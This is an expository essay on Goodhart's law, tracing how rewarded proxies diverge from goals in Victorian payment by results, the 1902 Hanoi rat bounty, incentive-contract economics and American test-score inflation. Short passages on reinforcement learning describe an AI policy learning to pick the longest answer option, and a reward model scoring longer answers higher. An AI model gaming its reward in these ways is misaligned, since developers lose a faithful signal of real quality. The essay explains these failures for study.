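# Rewarding one measurable signal: how scores rise while the intended quality is missed, in schools, other adaptive systems and AI reward models

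## Goal, proxy and optimisation: the terms needed

People who want a quality that they cannot measure often measure something close to it and reward that instead. Governments want educated children and fund schools by test results. Banks want loyal customers and pay staff for each account they open. Developers of AI systems want helpful programs and train them towards a higher score. The number usually goes up, but the quality may rise, stay the same or fall. Researchers in economics, education, biology and machine learning have tried to work out which of these happens and why.

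Economists know the problem as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. The wording most people know comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too strong if taken literally, because some measures still work as targets. This section uses the example of one school test to define the terms needed to distinguish measures that keep working from those that fail.

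### A reading test and four terms

Suppose a city wants its ten-year-olds to read well. Every June the pupils sit a test of forty multiple-choice questions, a machine marks the answer sheets, and the city pays each school a bonus that rises with its average score.

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, a 2024 review that compares such cases across several sciences, John, Caldwell and colleagues call whoever or whatever hands out the reward the *regulator*, here the city. The *goal* is the quality the regulator wants, here that children read well. The *proxy* is the signal the regulator measures and rewards in place of the goal, here the average score. The *agent* is whoever or whatever the regulator rewards or selects on the proxy, here the teachers and their schools. An agent needs several ways of producing the proxy, and feedback that makes some of those ways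 more common than others. It need not be a person or have intentions, so John and colleagues count peacocks and habits as agents too.

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the agent is pushed towards a higher proxy. The city can increase it by doubling the bonus or by closing the lowest-scoring schools. An animal breeder increases it by keeping fewer animals from each generation, and an AI developer by running more training steps. If the city never acted on the scores, the pressure would be close to zero, and the average score might be a fairly good guide to how well the children read.

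### Objective and partial

A measure is *objective*, in the sense used here, when graders agree on the result. The reading test is objective because two people who mark the same answer sheet will both arrive at the same score, such as 31 out of 40. This makes the score hard to dispute or distort through favouritism, which is much of the reason administrators like such tests.

However, agreement between graders does not show how much of reading the forty questions cover. A measure is *partial* when it covers only some of what matters. This test measures whether a child can understand a short passage and pick the right option. It does not measure whether she can finish a long book, read aloud so that others want to listen, or notice that a writer is bluffing, or whether she ever opens a book by choice. Each of these is an *unmentioned feature*, a part of the goal that the proxy does not measure.

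How objective a measure is and how much it covers vary separately. A count of the words a child reads aloud in a minute is highly objective but covers very little. A teacher's end-of-year letter about the same child covers far more, but two teachers might write quite different ones. A better scanner or a clearer answer key makes the city's test more objective without increasing what it covers.

John and colleagues think that regulators can rarely reward a goal directly, without a proxy, and their reasons apply well to schools. The first is what they call legibility. Nobody can watch all the reading that a child does, so the city has to pick something that it can see and that schools can recognise as what it pays for. The second is the limit of prediction. Part of what the city wants is an adult who reads well at thirty, and a perfect proxy would have to account for every consequence of every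 lesson. The third is that the city must rank schools to divide money between them. A consistent ranking amounts to placing them all on one scale, even where one school is strong on vocabulary and another on long books. The single number may summarise many measurements, but it still fixes how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another.

### Three causal routes

A partial proxy does harm only when agents respond to the reward. John and colleagues describe this response with a simple causal diagram in which some actions bring about the goal without affecting the proxy, some raise the proxy without serving the goal, and some do both. The regulator rewards the proxy in the hope of getting more of the actions that do both. But the agent gains from whatever raises the proxy most easily, so it tends to shift effort towards actions that serve only the proxy, possibly away from actions that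 serve only the goal.

This example of the shift uses invented figures. A teacher has ten hours a week for reading, and each hour adds the following amounts to her pupils' scores and to their reading ability.

| Activity | Test points per hour | Reading gained per hour | Hours before the bonus | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library reading | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Comprehension lessons | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
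| Drill in multiple-choice technique | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Before the bonus, her class gains 6 test points and 9 units of reading. Once the bonus starts, she moves her five library hours into drill, which raises the gain in points to 16 and lowers the gain in reading to 4. If an hour of drill added only half a point, comprehension lessons would yield the most points per hour. Moving all ten hours to them would raise the gain in points from 4.5 to 10 and the gain in reading from 9 to 10. The bonus has the same form and the test is a partial measure in both cases, but the activity that yields the most points per hour is different.

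It is an empirical question whether the easiest way to raise a proxy usually bypasses the goal. John and colleagues say only that, in practice, actions that serve the proxy alone often seem easier. Their opening example, an extreme one, is from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials afraid of bubonic plague offered a reward for every dead rat. Deliveries soared, but the rats underground seemed as numerous as ever. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent per tail instead and opened the scheme to the general population. Residents soon noticed live rats without tails, perhaps released to breed, and some people began to farm rats. Cutting off a wild rat's tail and letting it go served only the proxy, whereas killing it would have served the goal too. Farming not only diverted effort but worked against the goal, because when the officials ended the scheme,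 the farmers released their worthless stock and the city had a surge of rats.

### When the pressure arises, and what holds it back

John and colleagues name two conditions under which pressure towards this kind of failure arises. First, feedback on the proxy must have consequences for the agent. Many of the commentators they cite add that higher stakes increase the pressure. Second, there must be many causal routes to the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. The city's test meets both conditions, because money depends on the score and a school can raise the score by teaching, drilling, choosing who sits the test, or tampering with the answer sheets.

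John and colleagues argue that the more complex the system, the less likely it is that the best way to raise the proxy is also the best way to reach the goal. A regulator cannot list every possible action and its consequences, and agents who look for easy ways to raise the proxy are searching among exactly the actions the regulator failed to consider. Even without deliberate search, random variation and selection on the proxy will sooner or later turn up the same actions. This is plausible, but they call the link between complexity and failure a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing, and they have no formal model of the general mechanism. They base their argument on how often the pattern recurs across fields.

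They are also clear that a pressure towards failure does not guarantee failure, and by failure they mean a divergence between proxy and goal, which may be slight. Several things can hold it back:

- Some proxies have so tight a causal link to the goal that an agent can hardly produce one without the other. A test that asks a child to read an unfamiliar page aloud is harder to fake than one that asks her to tick a box.
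- Where only relative position counts, everybody's proxy may rise together and still be informative. If every school gains ten points from drill, the order of the schools does not change, although the scores no longer mean what they used to.
- The regulator may be able to live with a looser link between proxy and goal.
- The regulator may itself be under pressure. A company that pays its staff for the wrong thing loses money and may go bankrupt, which gives its managers a reason to change the measure. Many public institutions face no such check, and there John and colleagues expect failures to last longer and go further.

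### Four ways a proxy and a goal come apart

The causal diagram explains why effort moves, but it is less informative about the statistics and about whose action breaks the link between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. The paper begins with a regulator who can see the proxy M but not the goal G, and who accepts only cases where M reaches a threshold c. A higher c means more optimisation pressure.

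In the *regressional* form, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, M = G + noise, so a regulator who selects for a high M also selects for luck. The pupil with the top score in June is probably a good reader who was also lucky that day. If reading ability and luck are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a pupil who scores 20 points above average can be expected to be only 10 points above average in reading. The pupils the city selects will therefore tend to read less well than their scores suggest, but a higher threshold still picks out better readers on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, treats this as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the error can correct for it with Bayes' rule.

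The distribution of the errors matters a great deal. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), only a very weak form of the law holds when the errors follow a bell curve. If they instead follow a power law, huge errors are uncommon but far from negligible. If their distribution also has a thicker tail than that of the goal, then among the very highest scores, a higher proxy score goes with *less* of the goal. For example, if a few weak readers got hold of the answer key to a test, a higher score near the top of the list would become a sign of cheating.

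In the *extremal* case, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not outside it. Among most ten-year-olds, faster readers understand more, but a school that trains children to reach 600 words a minute gets children who skim. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The regulator may have fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of cases, such as a straight line through what is really a curve. Or the relationship itself may change at some point, as when the wind exceeds what a wind gauge can register. *Embedded Agency* compares the extremal case to extrapolation and the regressional case to interpolation, and notes that a sharp change beyond the familiar range is harder to anticipate.

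In the *causal* case, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. A teacher who sets and marks her own tests, and then raises every weak grade to a pass, changes the grades without teaching anyone anything. In a subtler example from Manheim and Garrabrant, the results of two tests correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If the teacher trains that skill in everyone, the correlation is likely to fall, and each test becomes a poorer guide to the other. The overall outcome need not be worse, but further effort of the same kind brings less improvement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel for AI. If informative answers happen to be long, a program that learns to score answers may give higher scores to longer ones, and selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

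In the *adversarial* type, someone else with aims of their own breaks the link between proxy and goal. For example, a school that wants the bonus asks its weakest readers to stay at home on the day of the test. This type differs from the causal type in who acts. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a teacher who alters grades is a causal case if she is the regulator, but not if she is an agent whom somebody else rewards. They write the agent's goal under an incentive as the sum of the agent's old goal and the regulator's proxy. The sum does not include the regulator's goal unless the agent already shared it.

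John and colleagues divide the four types into two groups. In the regressional and extremal types, the regulator draws a wrong conclusion about an unchanged world, while in the causal and adversarial types, someone changes the world. They consider the causal and adversarial types functionally equivalent, and add that a wrong conclusion becomes a causal matter as soon as anyone acts on it. This grouping is reasonable for their purpose, which is to give a single account of the pressure. The four-way division is more useful to a city deciding what to do about its test, because Bayes' rule can correct for luck on the day of the test but not for pupils who stayed at home.

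### What reinforcement learning does with a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by reward. The program receives a situation, such as a question, and produces an output, which is given a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal settings so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. The cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. Researchers call the rule that turns situations into outputs the *policy*. In the terms above, the developer is the regulator, the reward is the proxy and the policy is the agent.

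The procedure does not require the program to want reward, and it has no access to what the developer meant. Suppose a developer trains a program on the city's reading questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 0.25 on average. Suppose also that the test writers tended to make the correct option the longest, so that picking the longest earns 0.40. Once the program's attempts include that habit, training strengthens it. If some attempts also draw on the passage and earn more than 0.40, training can strengthen those too, and the program may end up closer to what the developer wanted. If no attempt ever does, the program settles on picking the longest option.

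Developers also apply pressure when they choose between finished programs by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed public set of test questions. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists ways such scores stop reflecting the ability they stand for, including training on data that contains the test items, selective reporting of results, and tuning towards raters' preferences.

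## From payment by results to the theory of divided effort, 1862 to 1991

Governments paid schools for test results more than a century before developers used such results to train programs. In England and Wales the practice lasted from 1862 to 1897, and school inspectors soon described most of the effects that later writers would state as general laws. A general model of how such payment divides a teacher's effort did not appear until 1991, when two economists published one while trying to explain why most jobs pay a fixed wage.

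### The Revised Code

In 1858 a Royal Commission under the Duke of Newcastle began to examine the rising cost of public education. Its 1861 report supported state grants to schools but proposed that much of the money should depend on an annual test of each child. Robert Lowe, the minister who spoke for the education department in the Commons, put this into effect with the Revised Code of 1862. He told the Commons that the system would at least be either efficient or cheap. According to Spartacus Educational's *Revised Code*, a school could claim 4 shillings a year for each pupil who attended satisfactorily, and another 8 shillings if the pupil passed examinations in reading, writing and arithmetic. A school with a hundred regular pupils could therefore claim £20 for attendance and up to £40 more for examination results.

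The scheme had a sensible purpose. The commissioners believed that many teachers concentrated on the oldest pupils and neglected the younger ones, and paying for every child who passed gave schools some reason to teach the slow as well as the quick. Few people doubted that children should learn to read, write and count. But the scheme used passes in these three subjects as a proxy for an elementary education, and the proxy left out history, geography and the ability to understand a page as well as pronounce it.

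Before the Code, inspectors had mainly advised and supported schools. Rapple's *An Example of Assessment in Elementary Education from Nineteenth Century Britain* describes how, under the Code, an inspector examined every pupil each year and the answers largely decided the grant. Most inspectors opposed the change, as did churches, teachers and school managers. Statistical societies pointed out that the commission's figures were unreliable.

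The best-known witness is the poet Matthew Arnold, who worked as a school inspector from 1851 to 1886. In his report for 1867 he found less intelligent life in the schools than before the Code. He blamed the rule that made two-thirds of the grant depend on what he called a mechanical examination, which he thought made both teaching and inspection mechanical. In his report for 1869 he explained how a school could prepare for the reading test. The teacher picked a book at the start of the year, and the class read only that book, over and over. When the inspector came, the children read their sentence or two from it fluently, and the school received the money for a reading pass even though the children could not read any other book fluently.

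An inspector could have exposed this by handing the child an unfamiliar book. Such a test is an *audit measure*, a second, unrewarded measure of the same goal, used to check the first. Arnold's reports are good evidence that teachers used the trick, but without such tests across many schools, they don't reliably indicate how many did. Arnold was also not a neutral observer, because he had attacked the Code in print in 1862.

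The government responded by paying for more subjects. From 1867 schools could earn extra money for results in subjects such as grammar, geography and history, so the proxy covered more of what schools taught. Arnold expected little from the change. "In the game of mechanical contrivances the teachers will in the end beat us," he wrote. If teachers could get children who could not really read through a reading examination, he argued, with practice they could do the same in geography. His objection is a good one, because adding subjects leaves less of the curriculum unmeasured but rehearsal is still the easiest way to pass in each subject.

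Rapple (1991), in *Payment by Results (1862-1897)*, concludes that the system was narrow and restrictive and removed any hope of quickly improving elementary education, which was in a generally appalling condition. The system's narrowness is easy to establish from its rules, but its effect on progress is harder to judge because the Code applied to state-aided elementary schools throughout England and Wales, leaving no similar schools outside it for comparison.

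### The Hanoi bounty in Vann's history

English teachers who drilled a single book at least taught their pupils that book, but the Hanoi rat bounty of 1902 let people earn money by worsening the problem it was meant to solve. Most modern accounts of the bounty go back to the historian Michael Vann, who found the episode in French colonial records. Made in China Journal's *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, a conversation with Vann about his 2018 book of the same name, places the bounty during the third global plague pandemic. The bacteriologist Alexandre Yersin had helped to link plague to rodents only a few years earlier, so it was reasonable for the colonial government to try killing rats.

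The killing escalated quickly, and Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* repeats a count of 20,112 dead rats on 21 June 1902. Officials still thought progress too slow, and labour strikes held up the work, so they opened the one-cent bounty on tails to the public. Besides farming rats and releasing them without tails, people smuggled rats into the city to collect the bounty, according to Culture Trip's *The Story Behind Hanoi's Rat Massacre of 1902*. The same account reports at least 263 deaths, most of them Vietnamese, in a 1906 plague outbreak. The outbreak came several years after the bounty ended, and the account doesn't link the deaths to it.

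Even without fraud, the tail count would have been a weak proxy for the danger from rats still alive. It measured how many rats people had killed, and a city with more rats can supply more tails.

In Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, Vann emphasizes colonial rule, calling the episode "a story of the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful". An English teacher who drilled for the inspector probably also wanted the children to read, whereas a rat catcher in Hanoi had little reason to care whether a French campaign succeeded. He had reason to fear the plague, but one more live rat in the sewers hardly changed his own risk, and he kept the cent he was paid.

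The surviving paperwork is too disorganised and incomplete to show what share of the tails came from farmed, smuggled or released rats. The evidence is still better than for the more famous story that gave economists the term "cobra effect", in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and residents began to breed them. Vann argues that nobody has shown that this happened.

### What Goodhart, Kerr and Campbell each claimed

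Between 1974 and 1976 an economist, a management scholar and a psychologist each made a general claim about cases like these. The claims concern different things, though later writers often treat them as one law.

Goodhart was writing about the link between interest rates and the amount of money that people and firms held. Central bankers had observed that this link was fairly steady, and they hoped to control the amount of money by changing interest rates. Goodhart warned that such a regularity "will tend to collapse" when it is used for control. He meant that a relationship economists estimate while nobody is trying to exploit it may predict poorly once a central bank does. This can happen without anyone cheating, and Goodhart did not claim that the goal itself must suffer.

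Strathern's better-known wording comes from an article on the auditing of British universities. She was building on Keith Hoskin, who had made the point in much the same words in 1996. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everybody expects to get one. Her wording refers to a single measure, where Goodhart's referred to a relationship between two quantities, and it omits his qualifier "will tend to".

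Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* argued that organisations often reward the behaviour they are trying to discourage and fail to reward the behaviour they want. Universities, for instance, hope for good teaching but promote people for their publications. The university's choice of what to reward was wrong from the start, even though its count of publications can stay accurate and measure the same thing for decades. Kerr traced such mistakes partly to a fascination with objective criteria and with behaviour that managers can easily see.

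Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on ways to evaluate social programmes, came closest to a claim about schools. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976; reprinted in a journal as Campbell, 2011) revised a paper he had presented in Hungary in May 1974. In it he proposed what he called "pessimistic laws", at least for the United States: the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

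Campbell's example of police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that a department solves, includes both kinds of damage. When superiors press for a higher rate, officers can distort the figure by not recording a complaint, or by waiting to record it until they have solved the case. The pressure also damaged the administration of justice. Campbell cited the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's account of burglars who received lighter sentences the more unsolved burglaries they confessed to. Skolnick believed that many of them were confessing to crimes they had not committed.

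Narrower education and false scores can occur separately. If a school's staff replace library hours with real comprehension lessons, the education gets narrower, but the scores may still measure comprehension accurately. If the head teacher alters answer sheets, the scores become false, but the teaching may be no better or worse than before. Kerr's folly describes the school that gave up its library hours. Goodhart's claim would apply to a city that had noticed, before it paid any bonus, that schools with high scores also had children who read for pleasure, and that now relied on raising scores to get children to read for pleasure.

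Campbell admitted that his evidence was mainly anecdotal. The nearest he came to a comparison was between Chicago's vote counts and its census. Elaborate precautions protected the vote counts and very few protected the census, yet people in the region trusted the census and were suspicious of the votes. He thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. The contrast fits his laws, but votes and censuses differ in many other ways, so two cases cannot isolate the effect of the stakes.

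His Soviet examples counter the objection that the authorities had merely picked the wrong number. Planners had found the value, weight and number of a factory's products useful as summaries before they made them official targets. A nail factory could then best meet a weight target by making only its largest nails, and a target for the number of items by making only its smallest. A target in monetary value led factories to stick to one product and avoid the interruption of retooling. Each change of measure altered which goods were in surplus and which were short. An American employment office had the same experience on a smaller scale. When it judged staff by cases handled, they held quick, ineffective interviews, and when it judged them by people placed in work, they concentrated on the easiest cases.

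### Contractors paid by test scores in Texarkana

Campbell's clearest case comes from Texarkana, on the border between Texas and Arkansas, where private contractors went into schools to give extra teaching to pupils who had fallen behind, using teaching machines and individual lessons. Their pay depended on how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test, and they taught pupils the answers to particular questions on the final test.

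The contractors argued that both sides had defined the goal as higher scores on that one test, so there was no gap between proxy and goal. Most people thought the affair a scandal, which suggests that the schools had wanted something they never wrote down. The case would be harder to judge if the contractors had drilled pupils on similar questions from other tests. Campbell reported that people were still arguing about whether that was acceptable. There are many kinds of practice between handing out answers and teaching the subject, and a contract has to specify which are allowed.

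Other programmes for such pupils were rumoured to use less obvious methods. Staff could give the opening test in a way that kept scores low, so that any later score looked like progress. Or they could admit only the pupils with the lowest opening scores. Some of those pupils would have had a bad day, and their scores would rise at the next test without any teaching. Someone with money at stake would then be deliberately using the regressional effect described earlier.

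Campbell still thought achievement tests might well be valuable indicators where teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value when the scores became the aim. An outside evaluator had discovered the problem in Texarkana, and the teachers' union acted as watchdog in a later experiment in Seattle, so he wanted institutions to make such outside scrutiny permanent. He also wanted to know why some official figures, such as the cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune. Like many writers, he assumed that several imperfect indicators would be safer than one, but he noted that V. F. Ridgway, who had reviewed the harmful effects of performance measures in 1956, doubted it.

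### Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of divided effort

Economists could calculate how strong a reward should be, which Campbell and Kerr could not, but only for jobs with a single task. In their standard model, an employer pays for results to get more effort, but this makes pay depend partly on luck, and most workers dislike an uncertain income. The model implies strong incentive pay where the measure is good and workers respond to money, yet most employees receive a fixed wage.

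Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain this with a model in which a worker has more than one task. Their opening example is the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to give up teaching curiosity, creative thinking, and good speech and writing to concentrate on the basic skills tested, and said a fixed wage would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom set out to find when the opponents would be right.

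Suppose a teacher divides her time between tested and untested skills. Her effort has a private cost C, in fatigue or in time for other things, and produces a value B for the city, which economists call the *principal*. The city observes a test result that reflects the hours she spends on tested skills, plus some luck. It pays her a fixed wage plus an amount *a* for each unit of the result. It has no measure of the untested skills, so it cannot pay for them.

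Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a bonus, because they enjoy it up to a point. The teacher therefore adds hours on untested material until one more would become a burden. She adds hours on tested material beyond that point, until the burden of one more equals the bonus *a*.

Now suppose the city raises *a* slightly. She puts in more tested hours. If the two kinds of teaching draw on the same energy, each extra tested hour makes an untested hour more burdensome, by an amount written C₁₂. She responds by cutting untested hours, and each hour she cuts reduces the burden again by an amount C₂₂. She therefore gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ untested hours for every tested hour she adds. If the city values one more tested hour at B₁ and one more untested hour at B₂, its net gain from the extra tested hour is

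B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

The best bonus, the one that maximises the value to the city minus the teacher's costs of effort and risk, is this net gain divided by a factor for risk:

a = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Here r is how much the teacher dislikes risk, σ² is the amount of luck in the test result, and C₁₁ is how fast the burden of tested hours grows. Economists already knew that a noisier test, which makes the denominator larger, calls for a weaker bonus. The new part is the subtraction in the numerator, which accounts for the untested hours that the bonus drives out. A more reliable test makes the denominator smaller, but even a perfectly accurate one leaves the subtraction unchanged.

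The best bonus then depends on C₁₂. If C₁₂ is positive, the two tasks are substitutes and the best bonus is smaller than the tested skills alone would justify. The best bonus may even be negative, so that the city would do best to penalise high scores. But if a teacher can lower her pupils' scores without effort, she can avoid the penalty, and the best available bonus is zero. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, as when children who read fluently are easier to teach to think about what they read. A bonus for tested skills then encourages the untested ones as well, and the city should pay more than if the tasks were unrelated.

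### A worked illustration

In this invented example, which leaves out luck, a teacher with no bonus spends 5 hours a week on tested skills and 5 on untested skills. Let u and v be the changes from these hours on tested and untested skills respectively. The changes cost her (u² + 2uv + 2v²)/2, and the city pays her *a* for each hour she spends on tested skills.

She chooses u and v to maximise her pay minus this cost, which requires u + v = a for tested hours and u + 2v = 0 for untested hours. The solution is u = 2a and v = −a, so she spends 5 + 2a hours on tested skills and 5 − a on untested ones. Suppose the value to the city is the square root of the product of these hours, so that neither skill is worth anything without some of the other.

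| Bonus per tested hour (a) | Tested hours | Untested hours | Value to the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 5.29 |
| 1.25 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 5.30 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 | 4.69 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 0.00 |

A small bonus helps because the teacher works longer, and at first the extra tested hours are worth more than the untested hours she gives up. The value peaks at a bonus of 1.25, returns to its starting level at 2.5, and reaches zero at 5, when she has stopped teaching the untested skills altogether. Her tested hours and total hours rise with each row of the table, so a city that looked only at scores, or at how hard its teachers worked, would see steady improvement.

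The example also agrees with the formula. At a bonus of zero, one more hour of either kind is worth 0.5 to the city. C₁₂ is 1 and C₂₂ is 2, so each extra tested hour removes half an untested hour, and the city's net gain is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The table leaves out the teacher's own cost, which is a². If the city has to compensate her for it in the same units, the best bonus falls from 1.25 to about 0.2.

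### When a fixed wage is best

In the illustration some bonus is always better than none. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result, that paying no bonus can be best, using the example of a homeowner and a building contractor. Delays in home remodelling are common and can be very disruptive, yet contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. Commercial building contracts often do. Speed is easy to measure, unlike courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice.

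Suppose the contractor finds an hour on speed exactly as tiring as an hour on care, so that only the total matters to him, and that a job done with no care is worthless. Under a fixed wage he works until more work would become unpleasant, and he is willing to divide the time as the homeowner wishes because he does not mind how it is divided. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour on speed pay more than an equally tiring hour on care, so he gives up care entirely and the job is worth nothing. A penalty for speed fails too, because he then gives up speed and works less in total. The best contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

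The result depends on strong assumptions. It requires the tasks to be perfect substitutes, which few are, and when they are not, a small bonus can be worth paying, as in the illustration. The contractor must also work willingly for a fixed wage and care enough to do as the homeowner asks. If he would do nothing without a bonus, a fixed wage buys nothing. The result also assumes that work is worthless when the unmeasured part is neglected. But if a city's children cannot read at all, a gain in basic skills may be worth having even at the expense of everything else, which was roughly Lowe's argument in 1862.

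Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why commercial buyers do offer bonuses for speed. Commercial construction is more standardised, so the buyer can specify quality and check it. Better measurement of one task makes it safer to reward another. This also fits factory piece rates, since firms that use them often inspect quality carefully.

If a task is hard to measure, the employer can give it to someone else. One teacher could teach basic skills and earn a bonus for results, while another taught higher-level thinking for a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, under their assumptions, an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, even when the two workers are identical. This works only if the tasks can be separated. A child learns to understand a story partly by learning to read it, so it's hard to see how two teachers could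 divide that lesson.

### Baker's angle between pay and value

In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, the economist George Baker (2002) reduces the quality of a performance measure to two properties. *Risk* is how much the measure depends on luck. *Distortion* is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises the value. He treats this mismatch as an angle.

The angle can be shown on a graph with tested hours along the horizontal axis and untested hours along the vertical axis. If one more hour of either kind adds the same value, the arrow for value points one step along and one step up. If only tested hours raise the score, the arrow for the score lies flat along the horizontal axis, at 45 degrees to the arrow for value. If untested hours also raised the score, but half as much per hour, the score's arrow would tilt upward and the angle would shrink to about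 18 degrees.

In the simplest version of the model, the burden of each task grows at the same rate and doesn't depend on the other task, and the worker doesn't mind risk. The best bonus based on the measure then achieves a share of the greatest possible surplus equal to the squared cosine of the angle. At 45 degrees that share is one half. At 18 degrees it is nine-tenths, so a test that measures even part of the neglected skills recovers most of the loss. At 90 degrees the share is zero, and it is best to pay no bonus.

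Doubling the points for every answer lengthens the test's arrow without changing its direction, and the city can cancel the effect by halving the pay per point. Only a change in what the test covers reduces the distortion. The angle also differs from the correlation between scores and reading. Scores and reading may correlate closely across a city because children in richer districts do better at both, but that is weak evidence that a teacher who tries to raise scores will also improve reading.

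Because the tasks do not compete in this version, a distorted bonus achieves less than it could but does no harm. Even at 45 degrees it is better than no bonus. A reward can leave the city worse off than a fixed wage only if the tasks compete for the teacher's effort, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of substitutes, or if she can raise scores by actions that do direct harm, as the rat farmers did with tails.

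Economists still use this framework, and by 2026 researchers had begun to apply it to AI systems. *Misaligned Agents* (2026), a paper about company managers, finds that the best contracts put more weight on the well-measured parts of a job, so managers devote too many resources to them. Stronger rewards for the poorly measured parts would only encourage gaming. The paper instead proposes selecting managers differently.

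### Evidence for the model

Holmstrom and Milgrom supported their theory mainly with patterns in how companies pay people. In the electronic components industry, firms used their own sales staff in some districts and independent agents in others. Researchers found that the best predictor of this choice was how hard managers thought it was to measure each salesperson's sales. Where measurement was hard, firms tended to use their own staff. This fits the theory if part of a salesperson's job is to build goodwill, which nobody can measure and which strong commissions would lead an employee to neglect.

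Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King provide a sharper contrast. They owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid the company at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The restaurants were otherwise much alike. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a chain can give franchisees strong incentives to sell because they also own the long-term value of the business and lose money if they let it run down. A manager with the same incentive would have much less reason to look after the restaurant.

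These patterns are consistent with the model, but companies may have other reasons for paying as they do, and no one had assigned the contracts at random. For schools, Holmstrom and Milgrom offered only an anecdote about a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her classes the answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. The model assumes an answer to the empirical question of whether honest teachers treat tested and untested skills as substitutes or complements.

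## How school test scores rose without matching learning, 1987 to 2026

Researchers can check whether American teachers who want higher scores neglect what the test leaves out by comparing results from two tests. Most states judge schools by their own test, and the federal government runs another that carries no rewards or penalties for schools. If pupils have learned more, scores on both should rise.

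The first person to show a problem with the scores was John Jacob Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia. In 1987 he noticed that his state kept scoring above the national average on a commercial achievement test, although it did badly on other measures. He checked the other states and found that elementary pupils in every one of them scored above average. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional radio town where all the children are above average. Phelps recounts in *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010) that districts bought these tests off the shelf and gave them without outside supervision. Teachers could read the questions beforehand or allow extra time, and a district could use the same form of the test year after year.

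Some of the effect may have come from real improvement. "Average" meant the average of pupils who had taken the test some years earlier, so every state could score above it if pupils everywhere had improved since then. The rest was *score inflation*, the part of a rise in test scores that does not reflect a rise in the learning the test is meant to measure.

### A test as a sample of a subject

A school test samples a subject in the way an opinion poll samples voters. A pollster who questions 1,000 voters can estimate how millions will vote, provided that nobody treats those 1,000 differently from everyone else. If a party gets the list and canvasses only the people on it, the poll will show a surge that does not appear on election day. Similarly, pupils' answers to forty test questions are evidence of how well they know the whole subject only if they know the tested parts about as well as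 the rest.

Suppose a subject consists of 100 equally important skills and a pupil knows 50 of them, spread evenly. The state test has one question on each of the same 40 skills every year. Teachers notice and shift their lessons towards those 40.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Skills known among the 40 tested | 20 | 36 |
| Skills known among the 60 untested | 30 | 14 |
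| Skills known in total | 50 | 50 |
| Score on the state test | 50% | 90% |
| Score on an audit test of all 100 skills | 50% | 50% |

The whole 40-point rise is score inflation. If the pupil knew 24 of the untested skills after the shift instead of 14, she would know 60 in all. Her audit score would then rise by 10 points, and inflation would account for the other 30. A gap between two tests therefore does not mean that pupils learned nothing.

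The problem in this example is that teachers know which skills will be tested, not that any of the 40 questions is bad. If the state drew a fresh set of 40 questions at random each year, the pupil's expected score would be 50% both before and after the shift, although luck in the draw would typically move the actual score by about 6 points either way.

Daniel Koretz, a Harvard education researcher who has done much of the work in this field, similarly argued in Education Week (2008) that scores become inflated when teachers play down material that matters for the conclusions people draw from the scores. Teachers can do this only if they can predict something about the next test, such as its content, format, style or scoring. Matching the questions closely to the state's curriculum doesn't stop teachers from playing down that material or make the test unpredictable. In *Alignment, high stakes,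 and the inflation of test scores* (2005), he had already warned policymakers not to rely on such matching alone.

In 1991, he and three colleagues reported a direct check from a large, unnamed district. When the district replaced one commercial test with another, third-grade maths results dropped by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years. The researchers gave a sample of classes the old test, which teachers no longer had reason to prepare for. These pupils scored about half a school year lower on it than earlier pupils had when it was the official test. The recovery apparently came from familiarity with the new test.

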